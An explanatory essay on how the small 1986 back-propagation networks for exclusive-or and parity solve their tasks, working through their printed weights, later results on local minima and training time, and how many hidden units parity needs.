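# Reading learned solutions from the weights of XOR, parity, encoder and symmetry networks

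## How the 1986 networks worked and what it means to read their weights

Back-propagation is a procedure for training neural networks, which are systems of simple computing elements with adjustable connections between them. In the mid-1980s David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams used it to train networks small enough to draw on a single page. They printed the strengths of the connections and, for several of the networks, used them to explain how the trained network arrives at its answers. The tasks were toy problems, such as deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on, whether a row of bits contains an odd number of 1s, or whether a string is the same forwards and backwards.

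Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) first described the procedure and the small tasks in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a technical report dated September 1985. MIT Press printed the report nearly word for word in 1986, under the same title, as a chapter in the first volume of *Parallel Distributed Processing*. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), a four-page letter in *Nature* of 9 October 1986, describes the procedure briefly and prints the weights of one of the small networks, for mirror symmetry. The three acknowledge that David Parker and Yann Le Cun independently found variants of the procedure, and Hinton's (1989) review of the field, *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, adds Paul Werbos.

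### Units, weights and the logistic function

A unit is an element whose state is a single number, its output. It receives the outputs of other units along connections, and each connection has a weight, the number by which it multiplies the output that travels along it. The receiving unit adds up these products together with a constant of its own, the bias. If $o_i$ is the output of unit $i$, $w_{ji}$ the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $\theta_j$ the bias of unit $j$, then the net input of unit $j$, bias included, is

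$$\text{net}_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,o_i + \theta_j$$

and the logistic function turns it into an output between 0 and 1:

$$o_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{net}_j}}$$

Suppose a unit A has weights of +6 and −6 from two input units and a bias of −3 (these numbers are illustrative and don't come from a trained network). When only the first input is on, the net input is 6 − 3 = 3 and the output is 1/(1+e⁻³), about 0.95. When both inputs are off, the net input is just the bias, and the output is about 0.05. When both are on, the two weights cancel and the output is also about 0.05. When only the second is on, the net input is −9 and the output is about 0.0001. So unit A comes on only when the first input is on and the second is off.

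A net input of zero gives an output of 0.5. An output of 0.9 requires a net input of about 2.2, and 0.99 requires about 4.6, beyond which the curve is almost flat. A unit whose output is close to 0 or 1 is saturated, and a reader can treat it as off or on. Doubling the weights and bias of unit A would raise its output of 0.95 to 0.998 without changing which inputs turn it on. Intermediate outputs, such as 0.5, are graded values, and they carry information in some of the 1986 networks.

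The chapter's notation for biases varies. A bias is equivalent to a threshold of the opposite sign. With a bias of −3, a unit needs more than +3 from its connections before its output passes 0.5. The circles contain thresholds in the drawing of a hand-built network but biases in the drawings of trained networks, so a positive number means the unit is hard to turn on in the first case and on by default in the second. The chapter also uses "net input" sometimes with the bias included and sometimes without it. The logistic function is applied to the sum that includes the bias.

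### Why some tasks need hidden units

The simplest networks connect the input units directly to the output units. Rumelhart and colleagues explain that such a network gives similar outputs to similar inputs, where two patterns are similar to the degree that they overlap. This usually helps, because the network can respond sensibly to patterns it was not trained on. It becomes an obstacle when a task requires different outputs for patterns that overlap heavily, or the same output for patterns that do not overlap at all.

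Hinton gives a minimal case with two inputs and one output. The output should be 1 when the inputs are equal and 0 when they differ, which is exclusive-or, the standard example in this literature, with its answers swapped. Suppose that a single unit with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and bias $b$ could do this, counting as on when its net input is positive. The four input patterns impose four conditions:

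$$b>0,\quad w_1+w_2+b>0,\quad w_1+b<0,\quad w_2+b<0$$

Adding the two conditions for equal inputs gives $w_1+w_2+2b>0$, and adding the two for unequal inputs gives $w_1+w_2+2b<0$. These cannot both hold, so no setting of the weights works.

In XOR, neither input alone is evidence about the answer, but a direct connection can only add one input's contribution to the sum. Hinton makes the same point about vision. If an object may be either black or white, the brightness of one pixel is not evidence for or against its presence, so the network has to extract relations between pixels, such as edges, before it can identify the object.

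In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed which tasks networks of this kind cannot do. They also pointed to the remedy, a layer of units between input and output that recodes the input. With enough of these units and the right connections, there is always a recoding that supports the required mapping. These units are hidden if the task does not specify their activity. Perceptrons, the trainable networks of the 1960s, also had "feature analysers" between input and output, but Rumelhart and colleagues do not count them as true hidden units in the *Nature* letter because people set their incoming connections by hand.

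Proving that suitable weights exist does not show how to find them. Networks without hidden units had a learning rule that was guaranteed to find a solution whenever one existed. That guarantee does not extend to networks with hidden units, because the task supplies correct values only for the output units. The learning procedure must therefore implicitly determine what the hidden units represent. Other approaches available in 1985 were to assume a representation in advance, train a Boltzmann machine (a network of randomly switching units), or use unsupervised learning, which does not push the hidden units towards the features that the task requires.

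### The learning rule

Back-propagation starts from a measure of error: half the squared difference between target and output, summed over output units and training patterns. For each pattern a forward pass computes the output of every unit, layer by layer. An output unit $j$ with target $t_j$ then has the error signal $\delta_j = (t_j - o_j)\,o_j(1-o_j)$. A backward pass computes the error signals of the hidden units from those of the units they feed, each weighted by the connection between them: $\delta_j = o_j(1-o_j)\sum_k \delta_k w_{kj}$. Every weight then changes in proportion to the error signal at its receiving end and the output at its sending end,

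$$\Delta w_{ji}(n+1) = \eta\,\delta_j\,o_i + \alpha\,\Delta w_{ji}(n)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the last term, the momentum, carries over a fraction $\alpha$ of the previous change. With small enough steps this moves the weights downhill on the error.

If an output unit is at 0.5 and its target is 0.9, its error signal is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no momentum, a weight from an input that is on grows by 0.05, and a weight from an input that is off does not change. If the unit is instead at 0.99 and its target is 0.1, the error is more than twice as large, but the error signal is only about −0.009 because the factor $o(1-o)$ is close to zero at both ends of the curve. A unit's incoming weights therefore change quickly when its output is in the middle of its range and hardly change when it is saturated. Rumelhart and colleagues believed that this helped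 to keep learning stable, but it also makes a unit saturated at the wrong end slow to recover.

A logistic unit can reach 0 or 1 only with infinitely large weights, so the 1986 networks were typically trained towards targets of 0.1 and 0.9, even though these were still described as 0 and 1. An output unit that should be on therefore needs a net input of about 2.2, and a larger input would not reduce its error, so the weights can settle at finite values once the task is solved.

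The starting weights were small and random. Randomness was needed because two hidden units that start with identical weights receive identical error signals, change in the same way and remain duplicates. It also means that, where hidden units have the same connections available, chance determines which unit learns which function.

Momentum, set to about 0.9 in most of the simulations, mainly made learning faster. The error surface often has long ravines with steep sides and a gently sloping floor, and gradient descent without momentum either bounces between the sides or moves slowly along the floor. The authors found that they got the same solutions without momentum if they lowered the learning rate, only more slowly. They usually give training time in sweeps (passes through all the training patterns) or in presentations of each pattern, which gives the same number. Descent can also end in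 a local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the error, although better weights exist elsewhere. The authors reported few of these.

### What a unit-by-unit explanation has to show

Once they had a learning procedure, Rumelhart and colleagues asked "what hidden units the system actually develops" when it solves a particular problem. They said they had no definitive answer yet, and that the representations they had seen so far surprised them. Whether the network gives correct outputs is a separate question, and for tasks with 4, 16 or 64 possible inputs, anyone can answer it by running every input.

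Hinton's equal-inputs task provides an example. One network that solves it has two hidden units. The first is unit A from above, and the second, B, has A's weights exchanged (−6 and +6) and the same bias of −3. Both feed an output unit through weights of −6, and the output unit has a bias of +3. The network computes the following:

| Inputs | A | B | Net input of output unit, bias included | Output |
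|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.43 | 0.92 |
| 1 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.43 | 0.92 |
| 1 0 | 0.95 | 0.00 | −2.72 | 0.06 |
| 0 1 | 0.00 | 0.95 | −2.72 | 0.06 |

Unit A comes on only for the pattern 10, and unit B only for 01. The bias keeps the output unit on by default, and either hidden unit is enough to turn it off. Since 10 and 01 are the only patterns in which the inputs differ, the output is on exactly when the inputs are equal. A unit-by-unit explanation like this one states when each hidden unit comes on, how it affects the output unit, and why the combination gives the right answer for every input. Without the last step, it would only describe some units, and that description could be accurate even if the network's success depended on something else.

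The table is a complete record of what happens, but it doesn't explain why. The verbal account does, and it can be tested. If it is right, cutting the connection from B to the output should make the answer for 01 wrong and leave the other three correct. When the connection is cut, the output for 01 rises to 0.95 and the other three answers stay correct.

The verbal account, however, rounds the activations, counting 0.05 as off. If the hidden units were at exactly 0 and 1, the net input of the output unit would be 3 or −3, whereas the actual values are 2.43 and −2.72. The discrepancy is harmless here, but a hundred hidden units, all "off" at 0.05 and all with weights of −6, would together subtract more than 28 from the output unit's net input, and an account that ignored them would be badly wrong. Rounding also fails when a network uses graded values, because it discards information that later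 units depend on. An explanation in words therefore has to be checked against the actual numbers, and how much the two can differ depends on the margin by which the network gets each case right.

Even a correct reading of a trained network's weights explains only the solution reached from one random start. Another start might swap the roles of A and B, which wouldn't change the explanation, or it might lead to a different kind of solution. One can learn how typical a printed solution is only by training the network again many times.

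### A reproduction from 2026

Sutro Group's *Hinton Problems* (2026) supplies some of those repeated runs. This informal collection of 53 small learning problems from Hinton's papers, completed on 3 May 2026, includes all the tasks discussed so far from the 1986 chapter. AI coding agents wrote most of the programs and the accompanying pages, and the work has not been peer reviewed. It was meant to establish a baseline for later measurements of how much data such training moves around in a computer, rather than to investigate hidden units. The programs run on a laptop, many in under a second, and for several tasks the pages report results from 30 random starts, where the chapter shows a single network.

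The set-ups differ from those of 1986, in places seriously. For parity and symmetry, Sutro Group used inputs of −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. The parity runs also start with the hidden biases already spread out towards the solution the chapter describes, so they are poor evidence that training finds that solution unaided. The 8-3-8 encoder runs minimise cross-entropy, a different measure of error, and start from weights within ±0.1. The symmetry runs use starting weights within ±0.5, a learning rate of 0.3 and momentum of 0.95, compared with ±0.3, 0.1 and 0.9 in the *Nature* letter. The negation network has six hidden units and no direct connections from input to output, while the chapter's network had three hidden units and such connections.

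The criterion for convergence is also loose, since exclusive-or, parity, symmetry and negation runs need only bring every output within 0.5 of its target, on the right side of the midpoint. The exclusive-or run shown on the pages ends with outputs of 0.22 to 0.24 and 0.78, well short of the 0.1 and 0.9 aimed for in 1986. The sweep counts on the pages are therefore comparable with the chapter's only in rough magnitude.

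The pages' measurements are more reliable than their accounts of the 1986 chapter. The parity page quotes the chapter as saying that the network learns parity for inputs "up to about size 8", but that sentence does not appear in the chapter's parity section, which reports trials with patterns of size two to eight. The exclusive-or page attaches the chapter's figure of 558 sweeps to a network with two hidden units, although that network had one hidden unit and direct connections. The pages for both tasks also say that the 1986 researchers perturbed the weights whenever training stalled on a plateau, and attribute the reproduction's higher failure rates to the absence of this procedure. Neither section of the chapter mentions the procedure, so those sections don't support the pages' explanation, though the measured failure rates remain valid.

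## Exclusive-or: one hidden unit that detects a single case

Rumelhart and colleagues began with exclusive-or (XOR), where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. They began there partly because XOR recurs inside harder tasks. Parity extends it to more inputs, and their negation task contains three copies of it.

Before training anything, they drew a solution by hand. Each input has a direct connection of +1 to an output unit with a threshold of 0.5, so either input alone turns the output on. With only these connections, the output would also come on when both inputs are on. A single hidden unit prevents that. It receives +1 from each input and has a threshold of 1.5, so only the pattern 11 turns it on, and its weight of −2 to the output unit then cancels the two direct contributions. The hidden unit acts as a third input to the output unit. If the task itself supplied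 a third input that was on only for 11, a network without hidden units could solve it.

### The network that training found

One of the trained networks has the same layout. Training took 558 sweeps with a learning rate of 0.5 and arrived at different numbers. The hidden unit has a weight of −6.4 from each input and a bias of +2.2. The output unit has a weight of −4.2 from each input, −9.4 from the hidden unit, and a bias of +6.3. Running the four patterns through these weights gives the following values, with biases included in the net inputs:

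| Inputs | Net input of hidden unit | Hidden unit | Net input of output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 2.2 | 0.90 | −2.16 | 0.10 |
| 1 0 | −4.2 | 0.01 | 1.96 | 0.88 |
| 0 1 | −4.2 | 0.01 | 1.96 | 0.88 |
| 1 1 | −10.6 | 0.00 | −2.10 | 0.11 |

The outputs are close to the targets of 0.1 and 0.9. The hidden unit comes on only when both inputs are off. The output unit is on by default, with a net input of 6.3. One active input lowers this to about 2, which leaves the unit on, and two lower it to −2.1, which turns it off. For the pattern 00, where neither input is active, the hidden unit turns the output unit off. Cutting the connection between them raises the output for 00 to 0.998 and leaves the other three answers correct.

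Rumelhart and colleagues call this "a sort of mirror image" of the hand-built network. The comparison can be made exact. Flipping both inputs never changes the answer to XOR, so one can replace each input $x$ in the hand-built network by $1-x$ and still have a solution. With $h$ for the hidden unit's output, the output unit of the flipped network comes on when

$$1.5 - x_1 - x_2 - 2h > 0$$

and its hidden unit comes on when $0.5 - x_1 - x_2 > 0$, which is true only for 00. Dividing the learned output unit's weights by 4.2 gives a bias of 1.5, direct connections of −1, and −2.24 from the hidden unit. The only visible difference is 2.24 in place of 2, and it makes up for the hidden unit reaching only 0.90 when it is on, since 2.24 × 0.90 is about 2.

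The overall size of the weights also follows from the task. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 need net inputs about 4.4 apart, so turning on a second input must lower the net input by about that much. A single direct connection produces this drop, and training brought the weight of each direct connection to −4.2.

The same kind of arithmetic shows what a hidden unit has to contribute. Adding the output unit's net inputs for 00 and 11 and subtracting those for 10 and 01 cancels the bias and the direct connections, whatever their values. The targets require the result to be about −8.8, so all of it must come from the hidden unit. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers generalize this in *Classification of all Stationary Points on a Neural Network Error Surface*. For almost any bias and incoming weights of the hidden unit, exactly one setting of the other three weights and the output bias gives outputs of exactly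 0.1 and 0.9. The exceptions are hidden units that have zero weight from one of the inputs, and hidden units whose net inputs for opposite patterns are equal in size and opposite in sign. For the hidden unit above, the exact solution has a weight of about −10.1 from the hidden unit, direct connections of −4.5 and an output bias of 6.9, so the printed network was near, but not at, an exact solution.

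The task therefore also does not determine which case the hidden unit detects. With the other weights adjusted, the unit could equally well detect 11, as in the hand-built network, or 10, or 01. The explanation of the printed network is complete, but it describes only one member of a continuous family of solutions.

### Two hidden units without direct connections

Rumelhart and colleagues also trained networks with two hidden units and no direct connections, so the output unit receives input only from the hidden layer. These networks have nine adjustable numbers instead of seven.

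Bland (1998), in *Learning XOR*, worked out which pairs of hidden units can solve the task. He first treated every unit as a simple switch and went through all 2,744 combinations of functions that three such units can compute. Sixteen of them give XOR, or eight if swapping the two hidden units doesn't count as a difference. In each of the eight, one hidden unit isolates one of the four input patterns, and the other isolates the opposite pattern, with both inputs flipped. A unit isolates a pattern by being on for it alone or off for it alone. The opposite patterns are either 00 and 11 or 10 and 01, and each pair can be isolated in four ways, which gives the eight solutions.

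In most textbooks, one unit computes OR (off only for 00), another computes AND (on only for 11), and the output unit subtracts AND from OR. Units A and B of the previous section, which detect 10 and 01, are another of the eight pairs.

The two isolated patterns must be opposites because the hidden units respond identically to the other two, which must therefore need the same output. If the hidden units isolate 00 and 11, the other two are 10 and 01, which both need an output of 1. If they isolated 00 and 10 instead, the other two would be 01 and 11, and no output unit could give them the different outputs they need.

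Bland calculated that about 1 in 1,300 random weight settings computes XOR when the units are switch-like. He then tested many millions of settings with logistic units and found that the solutions still fall into 16 separate regions, centred on the same 16 combinations, though the edges of the regions do not match exactly. One of his examples shows that reading hidden units as on or off can mislead. In that network, the first hidden unit is off only for 11. The second outputs 0.38 for 00 and close to 0 for the other patterns, so a reader who rounds would call it permanently off and conclude that the network gets 00 wrong. But its weight to the output unit is −37, so its output of 0.38 subtracts 14 from the net input, and the network gets all four patterns right to within 0.005.

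### The network that failed

Rumelhart and colleagues ran XOR hundreds of times, and learning failed twice. Both failures occurred in networks with two hidden units and no direct connections from input to output, and both ended in the same state, whose weights they printed. The left hidden unit has a bias of 2.0 and a weight of −2.0 from the left input. The right hidden unit has a bias of −0.1 and a weight of 4.3 from the left input. Both hidden units have large positive weights, roughly 8 and 9, from the right input. The output unit has a bias of −0.8 and weights of −4.5 from the left hidden unit and 5.3 from the right one.

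| Inputs (left, right) | Left hidden unit | Right hidden unit | Output | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 1 0 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 0 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| 1 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.1 |

Whenever the right input is on, it saturates both hidden units, so the left input makes no difference. The network therefore gives 01 and 11 the same output, although they need different ones. The terms summed at the output unit cancel (−4.5 + 5.3 − 0.8 = 0), so the output is 0.5, the best compromise between the targets of 0.9 and 0.1.

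The network reached this state after 6,587 presentations of each pattern with a learning rate of 0.25. Further training only made the weights larger. At the printed values, the two merged patterns, 01 and 11, still differ slightly because neither hidden unit is at exactly 1. The left hidden unit, which pushes the output down, is slightly less active for 11 than for 01. The right hidden unit, which pushes the output up, is slightly more active for 11. Both differences raise the output for 11 above the output for 01, and the task requires the reverse. Gradient descent therefore reduces the error by shrinking these differences, increasing the weights from the right input and saturating the hidden units further.

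### Whether the failed network was at a local minimum

Rumelhart and colleagues called this state a local minimum, and for some years other researchers agreed that XOR had local minima. Bland reports that Lisboa and Perantonis claimed in 1991 to have found four types analytically. In one type, two outputs are correct and two are 0.5, as in the failed network.

Later proofs contradict this, although their titles and abstracts seem at first to disagree with each other. Hamey (1998), in *XOR has no local minima*, looked for paths along which training could leave each supposed minimum, and concluded that there are no local minima. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1999), in *The local minima of the error surface of the 2-2-1 XOR network*, describe regions of local minima, in which at least one hidden unit is saturated for two or more patterns. But they also prove that from every finite setting of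 the weights there is a path to zero error along which the error always falls.

The two results are consistent if "saturated" means an output of exactly 0 or 1, which a logistic unit reaches only with infinite weights. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, summarise that the supposed minima lie at infinity and that there are none at finite weights. The printed network was therefore on a very gentle slope, not at a local minimum. As its weights grow without bound, its error approaches a limit that is still half the error of a network that outputs 0.5 for every input. The chapter's remark about growing weights already suggests this, since the weights would have stopped changing at a finite minimum, where the gradient is zero.

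One can sketch a way out from the printed weights. As long as the right input saturates both hidden units, the left input's weights matter only for 00 and 10, and the right hidden unit can mostly distinguish those two cases on its own. The left hidden unit's weight from the left input can therefore move from −2.0 to a small positive value while the other weights adjust to keep 00 and 10 correct. The left hidden unit is then slightly more active for 11 than for 01, so it pushes the two outputs apart in the right direction. From there, reducing its weight from the right input lowers the error. Gradient descent misses this route because it follows the steepest slope at each step, and the first part of the route is almost level.

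Bland's numerical work suggests that this is typical. He started back-propagation from one representative of each of his 2,744 combinations, and 85% of the runs failed to find a solution in a practical number of iterations. But he could construct a descending path to a solution from every point where a run had stopped. He did the same for the examples that Lisboa and Perantonis had published. One of these examples, of the same type as the failed network, hardly moved in 100,000 iterations of back-propagation, but had descending paths to two different solutions. Bland checked his paths in small finite steps and used targets of 0 and 1, so his results support the claim but do not prove it.

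The distinction would have made little practical difference to someone training the network in 1985. Computers also store numbers with limited precision, so a logistic unit's output rounds to exactly 1 at a net input of about 17 in single precision, or about 37 in double precision. Its error signal then becomes exactly zero, and the minimum at infinity becomes a real trap. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers say this is why experiments with higher precision find fewer "local minima". Raising the learning rate can also help. Rumelhart and colleagues report that the network escaped at rates of 0.5 or above, although they thought very small rates were generally the better protection.

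In the network with one hidden unit and direct connections, every minimum has zero error, and every other point where the gradient vanishes is a saddle point, from which the error falls in some directions and rises in others. *The Error Surface of the Simplest XOR Network Has Only Global Minima* (1996) proves this and concludes that training reaches a correct solution in the limit with probability one. This agrees with the chapter, where both failures came from the other design.

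The result does not extend to larger networks in general. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1999), in *A local minimum for the 2-3-1 XOR network*, found a region of local minima with nonzero error when XOR has three hidden units, contradicting a supposed proof that none exist. Fukumizu and Amari prove that larger networks can have local minima under certain conditions, because the best solution of a network with one fewer hidden unit reappears in the larger network as a line of points with zero gradient. Saddle points still seem far more common. Coetzee and Stonick, in *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem*, computed many zero-gradient points for two small problems and found that saddles vastly outnumbered minima.

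### Training time and starting weights

Yves Chauvin, a student in Rumelhart's laboratory, measured how the number of hidden units affects training time in networks without direct connections. He trained each network until the error was 0.01 per pattern, with a learning rate of 0.25. Two hidden units needed about 245 presentations of each pattern on average, and 32 needed about 120. Rumelhart and colleagues summarise his results as

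$$P = 280 - 33\log_2 H$$

where $P$ is the number of presentations and $H$ the number of hidden units. Each doubling of the hidden layer saves 33 presentations. The formula holds up to about 40 units, and it can't hold much further, since it would reach zero at around 360. It also counts presentations and not computing work. A network with 32 hidden units has 129 weights and biases to adjust at each step, compared with 9 for two hidden units, so the larger network does about seven times as much work in total. With eight hidden units, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.75 cut the average from about 450 presentations to 68, and higher rates made training unstable.

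Kolen and Pollack (1990) state the opposite in *Scenes from Exclusive-Or*, where they say several researchers had noticed that adding hidden units slows training. They cite earlier work for this and did not measure it themselves, so Chauvin's figures are the better evidence on XOR.

Kolen and Pollack tested the effect of the starting weights by training networks with two hidden units from random weights in ranges between ±0.1 and ±10. They counted a run as a failure if any output was still on the wrong side of 0.5 after 50,000 sweeps. Failures were rare only when the starting weights were within about ±0.5, and the failure rate rose from 5% at ±2 to 50% at ±4. Large starting weights can saturate the hidden units before training begins, which puts the network in the region where the minima at infinity lie. But they did not think that the flatness of the logistic curve alone could explain such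 a steep rise at such moderate weights.

They varied two starting weights over a fine grid, held the other seven fixed, and ran back-propagation 40,000 times for each map. The boundaries between success and failure were intricate and kept showing new detail under magnification, like a fractal. Even for OR, a much easier function, almost identical starting points could lead to final networks with different patterns of positive and negative weights. They concluded that the good record reported in 1986 came from staying in the calm "eye of the storm". However, their maps used learning rates between 2.75 and 3.5, roughly ten times those of the chapter, and they name step size as one cause of the fractal boundaries. The maps are therefore weak evidence about training with small steps. They measured the failure rates at learning rates of 1 and 2, which are somewhat closer to the chapter's conditions.

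Starting weights can also be too small. When all weights are near zero, every output is close to 0.5 and the gradient is very weak. In the run shown on the page for Sutro Group's 2026 reproduction, the error stayed at the level of a network that always outputs 0.5 for about 1,000 sweeps, then fell quickly. Narrowing the starting range from ±0.5 to ±0.3 raised the median training time with two hidden units from 730 sweeps to 1,648. Fukumizu and Amari point out that such plateaus in the error are easily mistaken for local minima.

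With the wider range and a limit of 5,000 sweeps, Sutro Group's networks performed as follows:

| Network | Runs that succeeded | Median sweeps | Range of sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit, direct connections | 29 of 30 | 1,005 | 357 to 3,682 |
| Two hidden units, no direct connections | 25 of 30 | 730 | 474 to 2,489 |

The 558 sweeps of the 1985 network fall well within the range for its design. The single failure in that row was probably just a slow run, since this design has been proved to have no bad minima. However, the proof assumes targets such as 0.1 and 0.9, and Sutro Group used 0 and 1. The five failures with two hidden units are harder to interpret. All five stalled with about half the patterns correct, which could mean a long plateau near the start or a merged pair of patterns like the one in 1985. Sutro Group did not examine their weights to find out which.

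## Parity: hidden units that count the inputs

In the parity task, a network receives a row of N bits and should output 1 if the row contains an odd number of 1s and 0 if it contains an even number. Exclusive-or is parity with two inputs. Rumelhart and colleagues call the task very difficult because the most similar patterns, those that differ in a single bit, always require different answers. For example, each of the 16 four-bit patterns differs in a single bit from four others, all of which require the opposite answer.

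Knowing only some of the bits gives no information about whether the total is odd or even. If three of four bits are known, the two possible values of the fourth give opposite answers, and both occur equally often over the full set of patterns. Thornton (1995), in *Parity*, calls a task statistically neutral when no single input value makes either answer more likely. For parity, the same is true of pairs, triples and every other group smaller than the full set of inputs. Tesauro and Janssens (1988), in *Scaling Relationships in Back-propagation Learning*, chose parity for their measurements for this reason. They use Minsky and Papert's notion of the order of a task, roughly the smallest number of inputs that together give any information about the answer. N-bit parity has order N, the highest possible.

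### The counting scheme

Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on parity with two to eight inputs, generally without direct connections, and drew a simplified diagram of the solutions they found. The diagram has N hidden units, and every input has a weight of +1 to every hidden unit, so each hidden unit receives the number of inputs that are on. The hidden units differ only in their biases. Stork and Allen, in *N-bit parity neural network encoder*, a patent that restates the scheme, give the bias of hidden unit $k$ as $(1-2k)/2$, which is −0.5 for the first unit, −1.5 for the second and so on. Unit $k$ therefore comes on when at least $k$ inputs are on. This is called a thermometer code because the units come on in order as the count rises.

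The hidden units have weights of +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on to the output unit, which has a bias of −0.5. With four inputs, three of them on, the units behave as follows:

| Hidden unit | Bias | Net input, bias included | State | Weight to output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 2.5 | on | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 1.5 | on | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −2.5 | 0.5 | on | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | −3.5 | −0.5 | off | −1 | 0 |

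With three active inputs, the hidden units' contributions add up to 1, so the output unit's net input is 0.5 and it correctly turns on. A fourth active input would turn on hidden unit 4, whose contribution of −1 would bring the sum back to 0 and turn the output off. In general, the contributions cancel in pairs, leaving a single +1 when the number of active inputs is odd.

Weights of this size work only for units that switch abruptly, and logistic units need larger ones. If the incoming weights and biases of the hidden units are multiplied by 10, and those of the output unit by 4.5, the outputs are about 0.90 and 0.10 for all 16 patterns. Only the hidden units with thresholds just below and just above the actual count then have values noticeably different from 0 or 1. Rounding errors therefore don't accumulate as the network grows, so the hidden units can safely be treated as on or off for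 any N.

The hidden layer keeps only the number of active inputs. With four inputs, this reduces 16 patterns to five cases, and patterns with no active inputs in common, such as 0011 and 1100, get the same hidden code. Rumelhart and colleagues remark that unsupervised schemes such as competitive learning would not readily discover this kind of recoding. Those schemes tend to group overlapping patterns, but parity requires separating the patterns that overlap most.

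### The network that training found

The chapter gives the hidden codes of one trained network with four inputs and four hidden units. The network reached its solution after 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 patterns, with a learning rate of 0.5.

| Inputs on | Number of patterns | Hidden code | Hidden units on | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1111 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1011 | 3 | 1 |
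| 2 | 6 | 1010 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0010 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0000 | 0 | 0 |

The number of active hidden units equals the number of inputs that are off, so this network counts zeros. As with the trained XOR network, Rumelhart and colleagues describe the result as roughly a mirror image of the diagram. Counting zeros works just as well because, with four inputs, the number of zeros is odd exactly when the number of ones is odd.

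Each additional active input turns off one hidden unit, in the order second, fourth, first, third, numbering the units from left to right in the code. So the second unit is on only when all four inputs are off, the fourth when at least three are off, the first when at least two are off, and the third when at least one is off. This order depends only on the random starting weights.

The chapter does not give the weights of this network, but the signs of the weights to the output unit can be inferred from the codes and answers. When the number of active inputs goes from zero to one, only the second hidden unit changes. It turns off and the answer changes from 0 to 1, so its weight to the output must be negative. By the same reasoning, the fourth unit has a positive weight, the first a negative one and the third a positive one. The signs alternate in order of the units' thresholds, as in the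 diagram.

If this account is right and the output weights are about equal in size, cutting the second unit's connection to the output should spoil only the answer for 0000, while cutting the third unit's should spoil the answers for all eight patterns with an odd number of 1s. Readers can run such tests for XOR using the printed numbers. For parity, the codes are rounded to 0 and 1 and the weights are missing, so the network's margins are unknown and the explanation relies more on the paper's description.

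Rumelhart and colleagues write that they had not discovered this solution before the learning procedure produced it. They add that they often found elegant solutions by giving a network more hidden units than it needed and noticing that it didn't use them all.

### How many hidden units parity needs

The chapter also states that a layered network without direct connections needs at least N hidden units for N-bit parity. Tesauro and Janssens, Stork and Allen, and others repeated this claim, as did Fahlman in *Parity*, an entry in a collection of benchmark tasks. Whether the claim is true depends on the type of unit.

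If the hidden threshold units receive only the count, the network needs at least N of them. As the count rises from 0 to N, the answer changes N times, but each hidden unit switches at most once. With fewer than N units, the answer would have to change at some step where the hidden layer doesn't. This argument doesn't apply to threshold units with unequal incoming weights, because they can respond to particular patterns. Fung and Li (2001), in *Minimal Feedforward Parity Networks Using Threshold Gates*, prove that N is still the minimum for up to four inputs.

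Logistic units can do better, because they can also take graded values. Let $n$ be the number of active inputs, and let $[n\ge k]$ be 1 if at least $k$ inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Then

$$n - 2[n\ge 2] - 2[n\ge 4] - \dots$$

is 0 for every even count and 1 for every odd one. The terms in square brackets require one saturated hidden unit for each even number up to N. The first term, $n$ itself, requires a quantity that rises steadily with the count, and a single logistic unit can supply it if its incoming weights are so small that it stays in the nearly straight middle part of its curve.

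For three inputs this takes two hidden units. Give the first a weight of 0.4 from each input and a bias of −0.6, and the second a weight of 20 from each input and a bias of −30. The output unit has weights of 50 and −9.8 from them and a bias of −20.1. (These numbers are constructed by hand.)

| Inputs on | Graded unit | Saturated unit | Net input of output unit, bias included | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
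| 0 | 0.35 | 0 | −2.4 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1 | −2.4 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 1 | 2.4 | 0.92 |

The chapter's claim is therefore wrong for the logistic units its networks used. If readers rounded the graded unit to off, off, on, on, they would lose the difference between zero and one active inputs, and between two and three, and could not explain how the network works.

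The same construction needs N/2 + 1 hidden units when N is even and (N + 1)/2 when N is odd. Li, Hirasawa and colleagues (2002), in *Studying the Effects of Multiplication Neurons for Parity Problem*, give these numbers as a known result for sigmoidal networks, whose units have S-shaped curves like the logistic function. Setiono and Hui (1993), in *Some n-bit parity problems are solvable by feedforward networks*, trained networks that solved some parity tasks with fewer than N hidden units. They started with two and added another whenever training failed to get every pattern right. The four-bit network of 1985 probably had one more hidden unit than the task requires.

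Direct connections achieve the same saving without a graded unit, since they can carry the count straight to the output unit. In the hand-built XOR network, the direct connections add up the two inputs, and the one hidden unit subtracts 2 when both are on. *Solving parity-N problems with feedforward neural networks* gives N/2 hidden units for networks with direct connections and repeats the figure of N for networks without them. Sontag (1990), in *Remarks on Interpolation and Recognition Using Neural Nets*, found the same equivalence more generally: direct connections double what a network of threshold units can recognise, and replacing the thresholds with sigmoids at least doubles it.

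Stork and Allen went down to two hidden units for any N, but only by changing the units. Both receive the count, and one of them receives it reduced by 1. Their transfer function rises throughout but ripples around a straight line. A function that would serve is $f(x) = x - \cos(\pi x)/2\pi$. Subtracting the two hidden outputs cancels the straight line, and what remains is

$$f(n) - f(n-1) - 1 = \pm\frac{1}{\pi}$$

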